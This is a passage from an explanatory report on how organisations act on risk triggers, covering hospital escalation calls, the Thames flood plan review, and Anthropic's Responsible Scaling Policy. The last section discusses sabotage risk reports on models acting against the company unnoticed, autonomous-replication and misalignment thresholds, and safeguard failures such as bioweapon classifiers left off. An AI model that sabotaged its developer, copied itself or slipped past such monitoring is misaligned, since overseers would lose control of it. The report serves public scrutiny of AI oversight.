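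Patients met the criteria for one of these levels in 2,680 records, and staff made the required call in 723 of them, or 26.8%. Staff called the emergency team in 87 of the 273 records that required it, or 31.9%. They made the call in all four cases of cardiac arrest. Nurses recorded at least one vital sign every eight hours in 91.6% of all the records, on colour-coded charts that showed when to call, so a lack of measurements was not the main obstacle.

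How often staff called depended heavily on which sign was abnormal. At the lowest level, they called in 68% of the records with a high temperature, but in 13% of those with low blood oxygen and 7% of those with reduced consciousness. Fever is not obviously the most dangerous of the three. Some patients with chronic illness may have low oxygen or seem confused every day, and staff could reasonably treat those signs as normal for them, but could also miss a real decline by doing so.

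Many patients got help without a formal call. In 63.7% of the records that met the criteria for calling the emergency team, nurses had treated the patient themselves, for example by giving medication or adjusting oxygen. The call rate therefore understates how often staff reassessed patients, although a nurse's response does not replace a specialist's if the nurse has misjudged the problem.

*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) studied a respiratory unit in Nottingham, England. The score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and national guidance recommends an urgent review at five or more. Outside office hours, staff recorded 8,971 scores of five or more, and 586 of them (6.5%) led to an urgent medical review.

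This is far below the 26.8% on the Australian wards, but the Nottingham rule explicitly let nurses use their judgement to set an alert aside, for instance because a treatment plan was already in place. The nurses seem to have picked out many of the sicker patients. Patients who had at least one urgent review were more likely to die in hospital (24.4% compared with 7.3%), and the link held after the researchers allowed for their average scores. Of the 687 urgent reviews, 57.6% led to a change in treatment, including some of the 101 that nurses requested for patients below the threshold. Reviews at a score of exactly five changed treatment only 38% of the time, possibly because staff requested more of them just to follow the protocol.

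The studies count different things, so their rates do not rank the organisations.

| Study | Conditions that came true | Response | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maipradit and colleagues, 2020 | 40 code comments whose issue closed first | Developers removed the comment eventually | 75% |
| MERIT investigators | Patients who met criteria and later entered intensive care | Staff called the emergency team | 30% |
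| Bucknall and colleagues | 55 patients at one moment | Team came within 30 minutes | 0% |
| Considine and colleagues | 2,680 daily records | Staff made the required call | 26.8% |
| Gonem and colleagues | 8,971 scores | Urgent medical review | 6.5% |

The unit of counting alone can change the result substantially. If a patient has ten high scores in one night and a doctor comes once, the response rate is 10% per score and 100% per patient. The software figure is also high partly because it has no deadline. An organisation that reports how often its triggers work should specify what it counts as one trigger and how long people had to respond.

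### Why staff do not call

Staff who fail to call have often noticed that something is wrong. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review, summarises a 2012 study in which Shearer and colleagues interviewed 91 staff involved in missed calls at four Australian hospitals. About 69% had recognised that the patient met the criteria, and 76% were "quite" or "very" concerned. The most common reason for not calling, given by 52%, was that the situation seemed under control on the ward.

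*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries, with 599 participants. Barriers to calling for help included hierarchy, fear, the behaviour of the team that answered the call, and a lack of accountability. Some staff were too unsure of themselves to call, while others were overconfident.

Staff with more authority do not necessarily call sooner. The systematic review also covers a Brazilian study by Boniatti and colleagues of 1,148 patients whom an emergency team did see. In 21.4% of cases, the patient had met the criteria for at least half an hour before the call. This delay was more common when a doctor called (29.2%) than when a nurse did (17.6%). Doctors may have tried to treat the patient themselves first, which would fit the finding that people often wait because they think they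 are in control.

Encouraging nurses had little effect either. Considine and colleagues took their data from a trial in which trained facilitators spent six months on half of the 36 wards, helping nurses measure vital signs and call for help. Those wards did not differ significantly from the others at six or twelve months.

### Automatic alerts

An automatic alert removes the need for a nurse to decide whether to declare an emergency. Scoring vital signs does not produce a clear benefit on its own. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a systematic review from January 2026, found only low-certainty evidence that these scores reduce deaths. The apparent benefit came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, and the one cluster-randomised trial found no benefit.

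The best randomised evidence is for a different kind of alert, from software that looks for patterns in what nurses write down and when. Nurses often check a patient more closely when they are worried, so the software can detect their concern before anyone makes a call. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of the software in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the alerts and 0.95% in the others.

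*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 patients at one US hospital. The alerts were associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined measure of emergency-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. This result is promising but harder to interpret, because the measure counts a call to the team as a bad outcome, whereas the Australian researchers counted a missing call as the failure.

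RWJBarnabas Health, a group of 11 hospitals in New Jersey, uses software that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that the group changed who receives the alerts, sending them to the emergency team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor. It also reports that in a July 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients, team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of hospital stays, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers credit staff training and greater awareness as well as the alerts. Even with automatic notification, the team was not activated in more than 60% of these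 high-risk stays. Some of those patients will not have needed the team, since any threshold low enough to catch most emergencies also produces false alarms.

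## The Thames flood plan: a review that changed the schedule

The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, has a long-term plan for protecting London from the sea and must review it every ten years. The first full review brought one of the main deadlines forward by 15 years, before any flood forced the Agency to act. Like SUBSAFE in the US Navy, this is a favourable case, and it is unusually easy to check because the Agency published its measurements two years before its decision.

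London got its present barrier only after a disaster. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, recounts that a catastrophic flood in 1953 created the pressure to build one. Officials chose a site in the late 1960s, construction began in 1974, and Queen Elizabeth opened the Thames Barrier in 1984, 31 years after the flood. In the foreword to the Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), the manager of the Thames programme wrote that a primary purpose was to avoid waiting for another catastrophe to provoke people into acting. (TE2100 is short for Thames Estuary 2100.)

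### Putting off the expensive work

The barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, in east London. Upstream, walls and embankments hold back ordinary high tides. The Agency closes the gates when it expects water to go over these defences, usually because of a storm at sea. Downstream, where the barrier gives no protection, the walls are higher. The system protects about 1.4 million people.

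The Agency's studies for the 2012 plan found more spare capacity in these defences than anyone had realised. Based on the government's climate projections at the time, the Agency concluded that major new works could wait until 2070. Waiting was attractive because a new barrier designed in 2012 might have turned out too low or needlessly large, depending on how much future emissions and changes in the Antarctic ice raised the sea level. But it also meant relying on ageing defences while the water rose, so the Agency needed a way to tell when to start the new works.

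*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the plan's method, works backwards from a threshold. Planners choose an indicator, such as sea level, and the value at which the existing defences will need an upgrade. They project when the indicator will reach that value and subtract the lead time, which is how long the upgrade takes to plan and build:

decision date = date the threshold is expected − lead time

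The 2012 plan required a new or upgraded barrier by 2070 and allowed 20 years for the work, so the decision was due by 2050. If the sea rises faster than expected, or the work takes longer, the decision is due earlier.

The threshold for the walls upstream is an average of 50 barrier closures a year (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021). As the sea rises, more ordinary high tides will threaten to overtop these walls, and the Agency will have to close the barrier each time. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, which makes the gates less reliable in a storm. Higher walls would let the Agency leave the barrier open for more tides.

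The Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, barrier closures and the condition of the walls. It checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten.

### Assumption-based planning and signposts

The Agency calls its method adaptive pathways. It has much in common with assumption-based planning, which RAND, a US research organisation, developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from current trends no longer seemed safe. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the work into five steps:

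1. Identify the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail in the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to prevent an assumption from failing, or to bring the failure about if it would be welcome.
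5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

The Thames plan assumes that barrier closures will average no more than 50 a year until the upstream walls are higher. The sea-level record and the closure count are signposts for this assumption. The Agency also closes the barrier to reduce river flooding in west London, but intends to phase this out by 2035. In RAND's terms, the phase-out is a shaping action because it would reduce the number of closures, though it would also leave some west London communities at higher risk of flooding. The Agency also intends to secure land for a new barrier before anyone has decided to build one, which is a hedging action.

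Dewar and colleagues write that few organisations set out all their important assumptions, so planners usually have to recover them from documents and interviews. The US tax agency had this problem with its accepted security weaknesses.

A signpost is also weaker than a re-evaluation trigger, because it can show that an assumption is failing without requiring anyone to respond. In the Thames plan, that requirement comes from the fixed review dates.

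### What the ten-year review found

In February 2021, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.4 millimetres a year over the whole period since 1911. The recent rate was close to what the 2012 plan had assumed.

Annual closures had not increased by a statistically significant amount. The barrier was almost 40 years old and nearing its 200th closure, an average of about five a year. It had closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but one bad season does not show that the average has risen, and rain caused most of those closures. Carbon Brief (2014) counted 43 closures by 18 February of that season, 38 because of river flooding and five because of tides.

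One indicator had fallen below its threshold. The Agency wants at least 98% of the fixed defences to be in their required condition, but the share had dropped from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years. The Agency promised to prioritise repairs to the substandard defences.

The Environment Agency had promised an updated plan in 2022 and published it in April 2023. The table compares the main deadlines, using the Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

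| Task | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the updated plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The Agency brought the decision about the barrier forward by ten years because it had concluded that planning and approval would take longer. The date for having the new arrangement in place did not change. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, but new estimates showed much smaller differences in costs and benefits between the alternatives, so the Agency kept them all open and promised to reassess them by 2030.

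### Why the upstream deadline moved

The review brought the date forward from 2065 to 2050 because the forecast of when closures would reach 50 a year had changed. No measured indicator had crossed a threshold. Closures were averaging about a tenth of the limit, and the sea was rising roughly as expected.

The 2021 review had already pointed towards an earlier date, because the Agency was adopting a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting point for the spring tides, the highest of the regular tides. The Agency then improved its forecasting method, which had relied on the projected height of an average spring high tide. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes the new method, which the Agency and the University of Southampton developed in 2021 and 2022. It simulates many possible futures and accounts for sea level, storm surges, river flow,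 the accuracy of tide forecasts, and natural cycles that make tides higher in some years than in others. Brand and Haigh attribute the new deadline partly to the peaks of those cycles and partly to updated climate data.

The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that monitoring showed the sea rising at the rates the original plan had anticipated. The UK government's press release mentioned only better climate models and accelerating sea-level rise, so a reader could easily have concluded that the sea was rising faster than the plan had assumed.

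The scheduled review therefore prompted the change, and the threshold gave the reviewers something definite to recalculate. If the Agency had waited for closures to average 50 a year, it would have needed the higher walls as soon as it began planning them. Capital was a similarly late warning for US bank regulators. A forecast gives earlier warning, but it makes the trigger depend on a model, and when JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted a new model in 2012, a breach disappeared. The Agency's new model instead brought its deadline closer.

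The review could also have reached other conclusions. Downstream of the barrier, a better estimate of present water levels suggested that the Agency might be able to raise the walls later than 2040, even with the higher sea-level projection. The Agency kept the original date after considering other studies. The trigger seems to have fired, since the evidence was mixed and 27 years remained before the new upstream deadline.

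The process was slow, though. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, published the new climate projections in 2018, but the deadline didn't move until 2023. A five-year delay matters little when the work is due in 2050, but it would be far too long for a risk that can double in a year.

### Money and building

The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the updated plan from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, around 50% more than in 2012, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected. The Institution of Civil Engineers' project page, *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)*, describes a £450 million programme, under way since 2015, to manage the existing defences. This is not the large-scale raising of the walls that the review brought forward.

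UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* summarises a letter about the review that the plan's advisers sent to the environment secretary. The advisers called a long-term funding solution "essential" and asked the government to give the plan legal force in land-use decisions. A review can change a date in the plan without either, but raising the walls requires money, and a developer with no legal duty to follow the plan may build where a higher wall should go.

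Ownership is another obstacle. The Agency runs the Thames Barrier but is responsible for only 12% of the roughly 3,000 fixed defences, or 39% by length. Councils, companies and other landowners are responsible for the rest. In London, an 1879 Act lets the Agency maintain a neglected defence and bill the owner, but further out the Agency has no express power to make owners maintain their defences. ICE reports that engineers who met Agency staff in 2023 discussed whether raising the walls would need new legislation or a special organisation to deliver it.

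The Agency, councils and owners have until 2030 to produce a plan for raising the upstream defences, so the lack of higher walls there today isn't evidence of failure. The downstream work is due sooner, by 2040. The Agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan it instead of five, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030.

### Why reassessment was easier here

Sea level changes by millimetres a year, and tide gauges have recorded it for more than a century. Reviewers can miss a target date by months, as they did with the updated plan, and still have decades to act. The Agency had also fixed the wall heights in advance and let each review change only the dates, so new evidence about the sea did not reopen the whole design.

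The people doing the review had little reason to resist its result. Moving a deadline from 2065 to 2050 placed little burden on anyone in 2023, whereas grounding the Shuttle would have disrupted NASA's launch schedule immediately. The Agency has no competitor that could take over its work in London by offering lower walls. It also depends on government funding, so evidence that it needs to build sooner may help it. Outsiders also took part. The Met Office reviewed the findings on water levels and river flows, and an advisory group commented on the draft report.

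The Environment Agency (2011) had already recognised some of these conditions in its guidance to other flood authorities. It wrote that plans with trigger points are most likely to suit cases where someone can remain responsible for tracking the risk. Where that is impossible, or staged work would cost more, it suggested building in a margin from the start.

Even a favourable case cannot show how much the method contributed. Dewar and colleagues conceded in 1993 that following one plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works without a competing plan for comparison. London has only one flood plan, and a competent agency without fixed review dates might also have noticed the new climate projections and moved the deadline.

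### The barrier's own deadline

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of by 2070. According to The Greenwich Wire, senior Agency officials had told ministers that the gates were closing more often than expected. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build.

If those figures are right, the updated plan's 2040 decision deadline is at least ten years too late, because subtracting 30 years from 2050–2060 gives a decision date between 2020 and 2030. The Financial Times also reported that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035. If that is an average and not a peak, the barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the new deadline for raising the upstream walls. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some people at the Agency doubt whether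 raising those walls is feasible, given how many landowners the Agency would have to persuade.

The Agency responded that it was "actively assessing options", including upgrading or replacing the barrier. Its public guidance, last updated in December 2025, still gave 2070. The plan's main web page, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), shows that the Agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026. On a ten-year cycle, the next full update would not come until the early 2030s. To choose a replacement in time, the Agency may have to act on the new evidence before then, and ask the government for a much larger sum much sooner than it did in 2023.

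## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

The Thames plan could absorb a five-year delay, but AI models can gain dangerous abilities within months, and a company that stops to reassess them may lose business to rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the main changes in each version, so outsiders can compare the triggers with what the company did when their conditions were close to being met.

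In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all its models ran under ASL-2, whose security rules aimed to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state groups. When Anthropic ran a model at a given level, it accepted the risks that remained under those safeguards, and the policy's triggers determined when it had to reassess them.

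### Three days late

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of improvements made after training. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls:

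- Staff finished the latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer in the policy.
- Staff had replaced some of the tasks that tested whether a model could work on its own, although on one reading they needed to amend the policy first.

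Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk. The delay was short compared with those at the US tax agency. The missing techniques matter more, because a test that underestimates a model's capabilities can miss a threshold even if it is run on time.

The buffer was meant to let staff catch a dangerous model before it crossed the threshold between tests. A model passed only if staff predicted it would stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute, and the next test was due after a fourfold increase. But Anthropic had no technique for making such predictions with confidence and relied on rough estimates.

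Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the testing interval to six months. It explained that the three-month deadline had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and that the three extra days had produced better results. This is plausible, but a longer interval also leaves more time for a new ability to go unnoticed. Under the six-month interval, the late tests would have been almost three months early.

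Version 2.0, published on the same day, changed two other triggers. The original policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching it would have automatically required stronger safeguards. Under the new version, reaching the threshold prompted further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that the level of ability it had first considered called for ASL-3.

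The other change made the policy stricter. Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold to stay at its current level. This burden of proof was the opposite of the one at NASA, where engineers had ended up having to prove that a familiar hazard was unsafe.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

By May 2025 the policy had four main capability thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025).

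| Threshold | The model is able to... | Required response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN-3 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet specified |
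| AI R&D-4 | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own |
| AI R&D-5 | cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |

If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic had ruled out CBRN-3 for all its earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model met that threshold.

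This trigger fired on time. Staff tested the model, reported that they could not rule out that it had reached the threshold, and put the stronger safeguards in place by the day of release. The rule about doubt made it easier to declare the threshold met, because nobody had to announce that Anthropic had built a model that could help people make weapons.

Anthropic was also helped by preparation. Seven months earlier, it had published an outline of its planned ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers in real time, and a system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's restrictions. The safeguards were therefore ready when the model came close to the threshold, and the company could release it as planned. Reaching CBRN-3 cost Anthropic some money and inconvenienced some users, but the case is weak evidence of what the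 company would have done if it had needed to hold the model back.

### The insider footnote

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had not required Anthropic to protect its models against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", employees working for or under pressure from a government. The amendment extended this exemption to all state-compromised insiders, and to all sophisticated insiders whether or not a state was involved.

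Anthropic argued that the CBRN-3 danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Only a few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so Anthropic thought leaving them out barely affected the risk. For AI R&D-4, the danger was sabotage inside the company by the models themselves.

The argument is partly convincing, though an insider who stole a model and put it online could also give large numbers of people access to it without safeguards. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement eight days before it first applied, and outsiders will suspect that it could not have met the original. Anthropic did not say in its explanation whether it could have.

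### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had made a similar admission about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable. These reports examine whether a model might act against the company's interests without anyone noticing, and what would stop it. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report along with its determination.

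Whether the trigger fired depends on how much weight to give the formal declaration. The two responses attached to AI R&D-4 were ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already adopted, and a written case about the risks from misaligned models, which the sabotage report closely resembled. The company had therefore largely carried out the responses without declaring the threshold met. But in February 2026 it relied on subjective judgement to say that the model had not crossed the research threshold, despite its doubts. In May 2025 it had treated doubts about a weapons threshold as a reason to act as though the model had crossed it.

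Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy, and AI R&D-4 disappeared.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Earlier versions required specific safeguards before Anthropic could train or deploy a model beyond a threshold. Version 3.0 divides the response to each threshold into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

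A separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outpaced safety research.

The new policy also requires regular Risk Reports on all of Anthropic's public models and some of its internal ones. Each report must assess the remaining risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose where the company's practice departed from the previous report. It must also consider whether some earlier decisions to start using a model internally still look reasonable given new information. Few of the organisations in the earlier cases had such an explicit duty to reopen their own decisions.

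The table lists the main triggers in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors.

| Condition | What Anthropic must do |
| --- | --- |
| Three to six months have passed since the last Risk Report | Publish another |
| It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has analysed in public | Publish an analysis of the model's risks |
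| It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed in public | Publish an analysis within 30 days |
| A Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that outsiders would need to assess the risk | Get a full external review |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for an external review | Get one, in public or in private |
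| About a year has passed | Commission an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures |
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |

The 30-day rule covers models that the public cannot use, which matters because a company may run its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. But the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model poses greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for deciding that. Anthropic could therefore keep using a model internally without publishing an analysis for as long as it had not made that determination.

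The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and any development decisions that follow from it. The board and the trust normally receive the report after it is approved, and must approve it themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. This arrangement is closer to NASA's before the *Columbia* accident than to SUBSAFE, where a programme manager cannot relax a requirement alone. The annual outside check covers procedure, not the substance of Anthropic's judgements, so it is likely to have the same blind spot as the audits of the US tax agency.

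### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer had argued for if-then commitments, worked at Anthropic by this time and had advocated the change. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky anticipates that some people will be upset to see the company move away from "hard commitments". Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises.

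The main argument is that a commitment intended to make a company safer can give its staff a reason to underestimate the danger. Suppose that declaring a threshold met would oblige a company to reach a level of security it cannot achieve for two years. The company would have to stop its most important work while its competitors carried on. Everyone examining the evidence would know this, and if the evidence were ambiguous, they would be under pressure to conclude that the model had not met the threshold. The same pressure existed at JPMorgan, where traders had to choose between selling positions and adopting a new risk model.

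Karnofsky also argues that rigid promises can have unintended effects, because people write them before they know what the risk will look like. For example, according to Anthropic's policy, if the most careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do research on the most capable models. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

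Anthropic conceded, however, that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept its promise and used an escape clause, of the kind Karnofsky had described in 2024, only if the situation arose. Version 3 instead changes the default when the evidence is unclear, from favouring stopping to favouring going ahead. Anthropic must now delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or strong evidence that they are handling the risk well. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

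### The critics' case

Some critics object mainly that Anthropic went back on its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Employees choosing where to work and officials deciding whether to regulate could have treated the pledge to pause as firmer than it was. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get that impression.

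Other critics argue that Anthropic removed the binding part of the policy just as it began to constrain the company. The changelog provides some support for this claim.

| Requirement | What Anthropic did | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test every three months | Extended the interval to six months on 15 October 2024 | The latest tests had finished three days late |
| Define the ASL-4 tests by the time it developed an ASL-3 model | Dropped the requirement on 31 March 2025 | It released its first model under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 |
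| Protect ASL-3 models against most sophisticated insiders | Excluded them on 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 applied for the first time eight days later |
| Have specific safeguards in place before going beyond a threshold | Replaced this with plans and recommendations on 24 February 2026 | It had said on 10 February that AI R&D-4 was increasingly hard to rule out |

Each of the four changes made the policy less demanding within about two months of the relevant requirement causing difficulty or taking effect. The changes resemble a senior OPM official's decision to extend every expired authorisation at once.

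But companies usually learn that a requirement is badly written when they try to apply it, so honest corrections would also cluster around those moments. Anthropic published each change and gave a reason for most of them. Some other revisions made the policy stricter, including the 2024 rule that staff must show a model is far enough below a threshold. Version 3 also kept the existing safeguards, since Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

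The change to AI R&D-4 is the hardest of the four to explain as an honest correction. Anthropic could have kept the threshold and either declared it met because of doubt, since it had already done most of the required work, or reworded it so that staff could measure it. Instead it moved to a research threshold much closer to the old AI R&D-5, which a model would reach later.

### Four definitions of one threshold

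Version 3.0 set the new research threshold at the point where a model's help would produce two years of AI progress in one year, measured at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. The difference is large, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

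Version 3.1, in April, specified that it meant the first. Version 3.4, in July, added that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI, because Anthropic meant the threshold to mark the start of a process that keeps speeding up. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the rate of progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" this doubling, so the threshold can be met before the doubling happens.

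A footnote gives an example of the arithmetic. Suppose that a normal year's progress combines three times as much computing power with algorithms that are three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, so the yearly multiple is squared and not merely doubled.

Anthropic defined the threshold four ways in under three years (counting AI R&D-4), which would make any trend in its own assessments hard to follow. Specifying abilities instead of productivity probably made the threshold harder to reach, but allowing for expected progress made it possible to declare it reached sooner.

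### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August, just inside the six-month limit. The second report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy allows. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the second report dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a system that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as unreleased.

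*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a computer security blog, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also raised its rating for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and applied that change retroactively.

The reason was a failure in the ASL-3 safeguards. The February verdict had relied on classifiers for biological weapons, but Anthropic discovered that these had been off for eleven months in the system where contractors gave feedback on its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap covered 133 million exchanges.

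Nobody noticed the gap for eleven months, which is a serious detection failure, and one scheduled report had already gone out without mentioning it. In the second report, Anthropic changed its earlier rating and told the public why, which is what a reassessment is for. The harm was probably small, because the company's contractors are a less worrying group than anonymous users.

Anthropic gave two worse ratings in its second report, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument that staff should find it easier to give a bad rating when it no longer forces the company to stop work. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but after reading this one wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, "It turns out I was wrong." Anthropic had chosen to disclose a lot of new information, some of it alarming, when it was not obliged to.

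On the other hand, neither rating rose above "low", so Anthropic did not have to change its plans. It was easier for the company to be frank about these risks than about one that might justify stopping.

### What the outside reviewers found

The first Risk Report argued that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR, the nonprofit that had helped develop the idea of such policies, reviewed this part and published the result in May. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that most of the tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure improvement. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated too. The report rated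 this risk "low", with what the security blog called "noticeably less conviction".

METR then reviewed two parts of the August report. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but needing the company's permission to publish still weakens a reviewer's position.

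For the review of automated research, published on 5 November, METR had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, which serves as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

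The difference between the public and private versions of the August report is more troubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

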